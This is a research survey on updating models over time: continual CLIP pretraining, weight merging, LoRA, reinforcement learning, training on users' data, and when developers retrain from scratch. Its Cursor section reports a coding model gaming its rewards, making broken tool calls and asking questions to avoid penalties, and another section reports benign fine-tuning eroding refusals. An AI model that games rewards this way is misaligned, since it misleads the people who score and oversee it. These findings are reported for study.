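CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists measures how well a picture and a caption fit together. The training program takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions, compares every picture with every caption, and adjusts both networks so that each picture is most similar to its own caption. For picture $i$, the loss is

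$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much small differences count. The program adds a matching loss for each caption against all the pictures. The trained model can then classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". It can also find the caption that fits a given picture, or the reverse, which researchers call retrieval.

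Image-text data goes out of date because new things appear and old words come to mean different things. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) found in *TiC-CLIP* that web pictures of "masks" shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones, and that COVID-19 brought images of things that hardly existed in older data. Newer pictures also show objects more often in natural settings than centred on a white background.

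OpenAI trained its CLIP models on data up to 2020. They were about 8% less accurate than newer models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, on retrieval with image-text pairs from 2021 and 2022. Standard tests showed no such gap, and the OpenAI models were slightly more robust on variants of ImageNet. On a classification test with dated images, the OpenAI models were only about 1% less accurate overall but about 4% less accurate on motor vehicles. They did about as well as the newer models on photographs from Flickr.

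The age of the training data is probably the main reason OpenAI's models did worse on recent pairs than on ones from 2014 to 2016, while the newer models did about equally well on both. The gap was also wider for captions that mention COVID-19. Some of the newer models trained on data from the same web collection as the test, which could have helped them, but it should have helped on pairs from every year.

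### Nine years of captioned pictures

Garg and colleagues tested updating on 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022, dating each pair by the first Common Crawl release that contained it. They trained models in seven yearly rounds, the first of which covered everything up to 2016. Each updating method got the same amount of computation in every round. For comparison, they also trained a new model from scratch each year on all the data so far, increasing the computation in proportion to the number of rounds. Over seven rounds, retraining used four times as much computation as updating.

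The table gives percentage results for the benchmark's "large" size. The ImageNet and 28-test columns are for the final model, and the retrieval columns are averages over the whole series.

| Method | Computation | ImageNet | 28 standard tests | Retrieval, earlier years | Retrieval, same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Limited replay, halving | 1 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
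| Limited replay, equal shares | 1 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 |
| Replay of all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 57.3 |
| Replay of all old data, longer training | 1.5 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| Retrained every year | 4 | 53.6 | 50.4 | 64.3 | 58.6 |

With equal computation per round, replaying all the old data produced retrieval results close to those from retraining but scored almost five points lower on ImageNet. Training about 50% longer nearly closed that gap and still used 2.7 times less computation than retraining.

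The paper's abstract gives a saving of 2.5 times, while its text gives 2.7 for this comparison and up to 4 for retrieval alone. The 2.5 figure matches the ratio in two smaller collections, from Flickr and Reddit, which had only four rounds. For web data, 2.7 is the better figure. At the largest size, the saving was about 3.1 times. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, against 73.3% for the retrained model, but there are no retrieval results for the retrained model at that size.

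Garg and colleagues tested two limits for owners who can't keep all their old data. Both allow only as much old data as new data in each round. One halves what remains of the older data every year, and the other gives each past year an equal share. By the last round, both limits cut the training pool from seven batches to two, and they lowered scores by one or two points on ImageNet and on retrieval from earlier years. Equal shares did slightly better. Neither limit reduced computation, because the number of training steps stayed the same.

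Lowering the peak learning rate after the first round made the models worse, whereas the much smaller monthly text updates in *TiC-LM* needed a lower peak. Starting later rounds at the peak rate, instead of warming up to it gradually, raised ImageNet accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Filtering the training data can make an update less effective. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to select pairs whose picture and caption match well. At the largest size, models trained on pairs selected this way did 6% better on standard tests but over 5% worse on dated retrieval. Garg and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the filter favours older pairs. An old model presumably gives low scores to things it has never seen, which the update is meant to add.

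### Twenty small updates

Owners may also want to teach a model a narrower subject, such as bird species or tissue samples, without waiting for next year's crawl. Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, compare such updates to minor software versions. Their test bed contains about 2.5 million pictures from 63 datasets, including satellite images, sketches, medical slides and AI-generated pictures of obscure animals. They train a CLIP model with 150 million parameters on 41 of the datasets over 20 updates, and use the other 22 to test whether it keeps its general abilities. They limit computation, adjusted for the memory each method needs, but allow unlimited storage of old data.

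Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most and forgot the most. Elastic weight consolidation preserved old abilities but left the model learning very little. Training only a small set of added weights fell in between. The best balance came from merging, which averages the weights before and after each update:

$$\theta_t = w\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-w)\,\theta'_t$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ is the model before the update, $\theta'_t$ is the same model after training on the new data, and $w$ is between 0.85 and 0.95. With $w = 0.9$, the released model moves only a tenth of the way towards the newly trained one. Averaging works here because the two models share a starting point and remain similar, whereas averaging unrelated networks normally produces one that performs badly. Merged models learned nearly as much as fine-tuned ones, and their scores on the 22 held-out datasets ended slightly higher than they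 started.

Larger models also forgot less, though not with every increase in size. After 20 updates without merging, the 150-million-parameter model had gained 9.0 points on the new subjects and lost 3.2 on the held-out ones. A model with 428 million parameters gained 9.4 points on the new subjects and 0.8 on the held-out ones. One with 986 million gained 10.1 on the new subjects and lost 1.5 on the held-out ones, and one with 1.37 billion gained 9.8 and lost almost nothing.

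The shape of the learning-rate schedule within each update hardly mattered. It helped more to lower the peak rate from one update to the next, as if all the updates so far belonged to one long schedule. When this long schedule declined slowly, the model kept much more of its general ability and learned almost as much, but a cosine curve lowered the rate so fast that the model learned far less.

Training on easy subjects first, rare subjects first or subjects in random order led to similar final scores, but random order gave better models in the early updates. Training on one whole dataset at a time did more damage to general abilities. An owner who can choose the order should therefore mix subjects within each update, much as Ibrahim and colleagues advise for text.

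The replayed data needs to include data from earlier updates. When Roth and colleagues replayed only pretraining data, the score on new subjects was 14% lower than with an even mix of pretraining data, earlier updates and new data. The best mix they tried was 90% earlier updates and 10% new data, with no pretraining data. That result may depend on the subjects, because the earlier updates already covered a wide range of pictures.

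The temperature, a setting specific to CLIP, was 0.01 at the end of training, and restarting it at 0.1 for the updates cut the held-out score by 20%. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.25, the model gives the right caption about 148 times the probability of the wrong one at a temperature of 0.01, but only 1.6 times at 0.1. The loss then causes large changes to weights that were already good.

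### How to merge models over a long series

With merging, the owner must choose at every update which weights to start training from and which to release. In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) compared eight combinations of these choices on the same test bed. They got the best balance by starting each time from a running average of all the earlier models and releasing the updated average.

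An alternative is to train a separate specialist from the original model for each subject and average them all at the end. This scored 54.6 on a combined measure of learning and retention, against 59.1 for ordinary training with replay. Adding replay raised the score to 58.2, and giving more weight to recent specialists raised it to 58.9. Merging therefore doesn't replace replay. In *TiC-CLIP*, a form of merging without replay also improved retrieval on earlier years by only 2.6 points, while replaying everything improved it by 9.5.

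The formula for combining the weights made little difference. Udandarao and colleagues tried seven techniques with the running-average approach, some of them elaborate, and the scores on new subjects differed by no more than the normal variation between runs, so a simple weighted average is enough. The running-average approach also kept improving over series of 50 and 100 updates, while some other approaches declined near the end.

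### Never-ending schedules for vision

*Beyond Cosine Decay* tested, on both images and text, schedules that hold the learning rate at a moderate constant value between updates. The vision models were masked autoencoders, which learn without captions by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. The researchers trained them first on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, then on a million pictures of places, and finally on 91,000 satellite images. After each stage, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

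| Schedule and replay | After ImageNet | After places | After satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine, no replay | 60.3 | 50.0 | 33.4 |
| Never-ending, no replay | 59.7 | 50.8 | 36.4 |
| Repeated cosine, 5% replay | 60.3 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Never-ending, 5% replay | 59.7 | 61.1 | 57.5 |

The never-ending schedule saved about three points by the end, and replay saved 21. Replay also helped much more than the schedule in the paper's language tests. After training moved on to German, the language models on the two schedules were practically tied on German tests, at 28.1%.

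Replay can lower accuracy when there is very little data. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images, replay with the repeated cosine schedule lowered average accuracy from 58.2% to 54.0%, probably because the model overfitted to the few stored examples. With the never-ending schedule, replay raised accuracy from 60.0% to 61.5%.

### Assistants that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language assistant joins an image encoder to a language model, so both what it recognises and what it knows can go out of date. In *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that mistook a Xiaomi SU7, a new electric car, for a Porsche. They collected 9,422 news items and new subjects from 2024 onwards and tried to teach them to two models from 2023.

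Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, one of the two models, raised its share of correct answers from 5% to 18%. Retrieving both text and pictures raised it to 41%, and supplying the right passage directly raised it to 56%. Fine-tuning also cut the model's scores on 12 general tests by 26% on average. Part of this drop came from worse instruction-following rather than worse vision. For example, when asked for a one-word answer about whether a picture showed computer code, the model wrote about the history of a program.

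Mixing in a sample of LLaVA's original training data, a tenth the size of the new data, reduced the average loss to 9%. Elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting left it at 23%. More varied examples helped the model learn. Adding a different real photograph of the same subject raised accuracy on new subjects by 43%, but rotating a training picture lowered it by 47%.

Correcting an old fact may damage a model more than adding a new one. In *MMKU-Bench*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer assistants on both kinds of fact. InternVL2.5's score on a test of whether particular objects are in a picture fell from 89.6 to 82.9 after it learned new facts and to 49.9 after it learned changed ones. But the researchers invented the changed facts by having a language model write false answers to questions, many about plants and birds, that the assistants had answered correctly.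 Real changes, such as a new office-holder, conflict with much less of what a model knows and would probably do less harm.

Lookup can sometimes replace training here as well. *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a system that describes a car's appearance in words and searches a database of written descriptions. Adding a new car model takes a new text entry, though this can only work if a description can distinguish that model from others.

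### Image and video generators

Research on updating image generators mostly involves adding a few objects or tasks, so it gives little evidence about updating on a yearly web crawl. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied four models that both interpret and generate pictures. They taught the models to draw 19 particular objects, one after another, from 6 to 10 photographs each. By the end, a quality score for pictures of the first object had fallen by 84% to 90%, though the models' ordinary picture generation hardly changed. When the same models learned seven question-answering and captioning tasks in turn, they lost only 4.7 to 10.4 points on earlier tasks.

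The researchers stored all 19 objects in the same small set of added weights, which made overwriting likely. *CLASP* (2026) instead trains one network to produce a separate set of added weights for each object. After 50 objects, it had forgotten about a third as much as a method called "learning without forgetting". The longest series in the paper had 100 objects.

Replay is expensive for image generators when the old data is gone. Many of them start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps, so producing one replay picture means running the whole process. Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Replay*, stop partway. At each step, a generator predicts the direction in which to move the unfinished picture $x$. The updated model $v$ learns to match the old model's direction $b$ on old paths and the new data's direction $b'$ on new ones, by minimising

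$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\lVert v(x)-b(x)\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\lVert v(x)-b'(x)\rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ preserves more of the old pictures. Stopping partway halves the average computation needed to run the old model. The method beat ordinary generated replay on image benchmarks that add new classes in stages, though these benchmarks are far smaller and tidier than the web.

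Image generators can also use web searches. In *World-To-Image*, Son, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a program search the web for pictures of subjects that a generator didn't know and use them in the prompt, which improved accuracy by 8.1% on their own test. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) notes that only a few commercial generators search before making an image, and that these retrieve only text.

For video, the closest evidence comes from robots whose controllers are built on video generators. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) reports that these models forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and that replaying recordings they generated of the old tasks cuts the forgetting by over 90%. A model that had forgotten a task still produced believable video of it, but the robot's actions failed, so checking only the video would miss the problem.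 Robot models that start from large-scale pretraining may need less help, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that a small amount of replay was enough to limit forgetting in them.

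## How are models fine-tuned repeatedly, including on their users' data?

Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to change a model's weights because it uses so little data. A set of 15,000 instructions with answers, at 500 tokens each, contains 7.5 million tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, one pass through it with an 8-billion-parameter model takes $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. This takes one of the chips in the earlier cost example about 15 minutes and costs about 50 cents. Owners can therefore fine-tune the same model many times, but each round can damage what the model learned in earlier rounds.

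### What a small dataset can teach

Fine-tuning works well for teaching a format, a style or a narrow skill. It can also teach particular facts if the examples cover them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about the natural disasters of 2025 from 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. After next-token training on the articles, the model answered 9% of the test questions fully correctly. After fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles, it answered 80% fully correctly, compared with 91% for a model with the right article in its prompt.

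Next-token training evidently needs much more text than these articles, or many rewordings of them, before a model can use the facts. But the set of questions and answers was about five times as long as the articles, so preparing one for a year's events would be an enormous job.

Learning new facts this way also makes a model less accurate on old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. They also tested it on other familiar facts that weren't in the training set. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new answers. When they trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

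How much the model forgets depends on how closely the new facts resemble old ones. After learning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Forgetting grew sharply as Kaplan and colleagues added more facts about realistic names. When they replaced the names with random strings, the model forgot almost nothing even after a million new facts, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain the forgetting.

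An owner who wants to change only the model's behaviour can freeze most of the weights. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept accuracy on familiar facts at 93%. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts.

This result suggests caution about some high scores for fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024. The models scored 28% to 33% at first, 32% to 39% after next-token training on articles, and 65% to 75% with retrieval. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised the scores to between 81% and 88%, but the models may have partly learned to recognise how a language model writes right and wrong options. The researchers also trained only small additions to the attention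 layers.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. It replaces each chosen weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank, which sets the adapter's size, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until training begins.

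The AI company Thinking Machines notes in *LoRA Without Regret* that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. One server can also keep many customers' adapters in memory and apply them all to the same base model.

Models fine-tuned with adapters such as LoRA tend to forget less than fully fine-tuned models, but they can also learn less. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on 20 billion tokens of code scored 61.7% on tests of earlier abilities with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. For mathematics, the two methods were almost equal. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning caused more forgetting over a series of tasks but had a higher final average accuracy than LoRA (64.5%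 against 59.5%).

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning when the dataset isn't too large for the adapter, but its best learning rate is about ten times higher. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters usually forget less, even when they learn the new task equally well. They can forget more at high learning rates, so the owner has to choose the rate carefully.

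A larger adapter may also leave much of its capacity unused. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) found that standard training concentrates the weight change in far fewer directions than the adapter's rank allows. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Adding a penalty that spreads the change more evenly lowered this perplexity at every rank they tested from 16 upwards.

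### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and software tools, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at each task and lost almost nothing on six tests of older abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning produced similar improvements but much more forgetting.

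They found that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task move from its original ones. They measured this as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and updated models give to answer $y$ to question $x$. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. These probabilities are invented:

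| Model | A | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards A and B | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on examples that all use B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

Both updated models are right 99% of the time, but the fine-tuned one no longer gives the answer that the original model gave most often. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with even and odd digits, and 71% in the language models.

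When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned the toy model on correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore matters more than the algorithm. A model's owner can measure the divergence without any of the old training data.

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues propose self-distillation fine-tuning, which needs only example answers. One copy of the model, the student, answers a question unaided. Another copy, the teacher, has a worked example in its prompt. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. This works because a capable model does much better with examples in its prompt. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42%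 of the problems without examples and all of them with examples.

With this method, the model answered 89% of the questions about the 2025 disasters fully correctly, compared with 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. It also learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. However, the method took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Some student models also copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from teacher models that had been given a text.

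Kaplan and colleagues used a simpler kind of self-distillation, a form of learning without forgetting. They trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that they had briefly trained on familiar facts. This reduced the drop in accuracy on familiar facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. Final accuracy on familiar facts was 91%, compared with 78% to 84% for LoRA and elastic weight consolidation.

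Learning without forgetting made no difference in *TiC-LM*'s monthly updates. It may have worked better here because half of the training questions covered things the model already knew, so making it imitate its old copy on those questions preserved relevant knowledge.

### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach is to store new facts in weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots in place of part of one layer. Each token reads only a few dozen slots at a time in each of four lookups. For every training batch, the program scores each slot $i$ as

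$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches also read it. The researchers sampled 1,000 batches. A slot that all of them read scores zero, however often the new batch reads it. For a slot that only nine of them read, the program multiplies its share of the new reads by about 4.6. It then updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

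The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, updating at most 500 slots in each step. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%. Full fine-tuning cut the score by 89% and LoRA by 71%. This was a severe test for those two methods, because each training batch contained only rewordings of a single fact. With varied documents, both methods learned more but still caused more forgetting than the sparse method.

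Most existing models have no such memory table. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to a finished 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then learned new facts with little forgetting. Both models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work in a leading assistant.

### Moving fine-tuning to an updated base model

An owner who updates a base model has to repeat the old assistant's instruction and safety training or try to carry it over. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the old base model's weights from the old assistant's and added the difference to the new base:

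$$\theta_{\text{new assistant}} \approx \theta_{\text{new base}} + \left(\theta_{\text{old assistant}} - \theta_{\text{old base}}\right)$$

They did this with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The table gives percentage scores.

| Model | Following instructions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 assistant | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
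| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus old difference | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

Adding the difference turned the new base into a working assistant without any training. But the combined model was only about as good as the old assistant on mathematics and knowledge, and it lacked the gains from Meta's newer fine-tuning. The method may be most useful as a starting point for further fine-tuning, which was faster and gave better results from the combined model than from the new base.

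The two base models also have to be closely related. In tests with successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, when the weight changes from fine-tuning an early checkpoint were added to the final checkpoint, its score on school mathematics fell from 65.5% to 19.6%. Changes from fine-tuning a late checkpoint instead raised it to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) presents adapters designed to keep working after the base model is trained further, but they don't transfer well to a model retrained from a different random initialization. Continual pretraining therefore makes old fine-tuning easier to reuse than retraining from scratch does.

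Phones can train adapters on a user's private data, but even a modest update to the base model can make those adapters less accurate. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *Heirloom* that Apple updated the base model on its devices at least three times in roughly the year to June 2026. When they copied movie-tagging adapters between two Qwen models with the same architecture, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

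When a phone upgrades to a new model generation, it can train a new personal adapter without having kept the user's own tags. The old personal model tags the user's stored films, and the new adapter is trained to match those predictions. Across three such upgrades, average accuracy was within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's tags. One migration on a phone took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

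### Products that learn from their users

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release a new checkpoint of its Composer coding model as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs tests before release. Because the cycle is short, the model learns mostly from its own recent answers. In a comparison between groups of users, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

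Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. The company sees such failures as useful bug reports, but it can act on them only if its monitoring catches them. Users may also give misleading feedback on purpose.

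Other companies have changed their terms to permit training on users' data. Under a change dated 28 August 2025, Anthropic can train on conversations and coding sessions from certain plans unless the user opts out, according to the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic keeps new or resumed chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. It does not use deleted conversations in future training.

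GitHub announced a similar change for Copilot, its coding assistant, on 25 March 2026, effective 24 April. The company trains on prompts, outputs and code snippets from individual plans unless users opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts business customers and the stored contents of private repositories, but not the snippets Copilot handles while someone works in a private repository. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's product chief said that training on data from Microsoft employees had already led users to accept more suggestions.

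### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery.

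The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. General instructions, including coding instructions, weakened refusals in most models. Medical questions and school mathematics mostly didn't, although mathematics weakened them by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. Training with LoRA adapters instead of full fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. On the three instruction datasets, Llama's compliance rose from 0.7% to 34–59% with LoRA and to 54–84% with full fine-tuning.

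The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each original model's internal activity and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, against 87% in the others. Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, but these results are good evidence that the models still contained the information about which requests were harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the step that turns this information into a refusal.

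If the information survives, an owner may be able to restore refusals without repeating all the safety training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the original model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, and writing it into the fine-tuned model's weights.

Owners also need to test refusals separately from other abilities. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark in which training on a series of new tasks eroded safety as well as general ability. But Shenfeld and colleagues used six tests of older abilities for both reinforcement learning and self-distillation, and these cover abilities such as common sense, knowledge and coding, not refusals, so a method could do well on all six and still leave the model less safe.

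A single safety check can't cover later rounds of fine-tuning. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, much of the internal change in models with weakened refusals happened within the first 25 of 200 training steps. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

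## When do developers still train from scratch?

Developers usually train from scratch when they want to change something that continued training can't easily change, such as the model's size, its design or the data it has already learned from. To add a skill or a language, they often continue training an existing model instead. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) described discarding the old network and retraining on all the data, old and new, as the most common way to absorb a lot of new data. They also gave a technical reason for doing so, which is that old networks can become worse at learning. Most of the evidence for this comes from networks much smaller than today's leading models.

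### Released models built on older ones

DeepSeek trained its first coding models from scratch, on 2 trillion tokens each. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) also describes training an existing general language model of about the same size on another 2 trillion tokens. This continued model scored 60.4% on a set of short Python problems, compared with 60.6% for the model trained from scratch, and 49.1% on MMLU, compared with 36.6%. The continued model was trained on more text in total, counting its general pretraining, but DeepSeek had already paid for that pretraining.

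For the next version, DeepSeek continued training a much larger general model. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, took a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint already trained on 4.2 trillion tokens and trained it on 6 trillion more. The new mix was 60% code, 10% mathematics and 30% general text from DeepSeek-V2's training data. The general text, about 1.8 trillion tokens, served as replay. The researchers had collected only 1.17 trillion tokens of code, so each token must have been used about three times on average.

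DeepSeek also kept training DeepSeek-V2 itself, to a total of 8.1 trillion tokens, so the two finished models branch from the same run. The table gives the scores of their assistant versions.

| Test | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult open-ended questions (Arena-Hard) | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) | 78.1 | 79.2 |
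| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| Search-engine questions (Natural Questions) | 53.4 | 47.5 |

The coding branch was better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts. Zhu and colleagues saw the same gap in a smaller pair of models and attributed it mainly to the coding model having been trained on less web text. If that's right, the coding branch mostly never learned the missing facts, rather than forgetting them. Starting from the checkpoint saved DeepSeek about 41% of the 10.2 trillion tokens that the coding model needed in total.

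Groups with smaller budgets often start from another developer's weights. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built its SEA-LION v4.8 models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 models to make them better at Southeast Asian languages. It further trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens and a 120-billion-parameter model on 33.5 billion, mixing in English reasoning problems and code to protect existing abilities. On the programme's own regional benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 46.9 to 51.6 and the larger one's from 49.3 to 63.4.

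The extra pretraining for the larger model took about 187 hours on 32 chips, which would cost roughly $12,000 at $2 per chip-hour. But the gains also come from post-training, which used a much larger Nvidia model as the teacher, so it isn't clear how much the continued pretraining contributed.

### What continued training can't easily change

A checkpoint fits only the network design it was trained with. DeepSeek's first coding models had up to 33 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them for each token, so the company couldn't simply load the old weights into the new design.

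Developers can enlarge an old network by copying its layers or widening them. Liew and Kato tested both methods alongside continual pretraining, in more than 450 runs, and found that one formula described the final loss on the new data:

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1} + E$$

$D_1$ is the number of tokens in the original pretraining, $D_2$ is the number in the second stage, and the other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. A larger $D_1$ gives the second stage a better start, through $\alpha_1$, but makes each additional new token less useful, through $\alpha_3$. The formula implies that longer original pretraining helps only while

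$$\log D_2 < \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_3}$$

If $\alpha_1$ were 25 times $\alpha_3$ (an invented ratio), a less thoroughly trained starting model would end with a lower loss once the second stage exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, new tokens. The slowdown was stronger when the researchers enlarged a model than when they only changed its data. Enlarging a heavily trained small model is therefore probably a poor way to make a leading one, though many of these experiments started from models of only 100 million parameters.

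The tokenizer used to be another strong reason to train from scratch. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer even though it splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the programme's previous one did.

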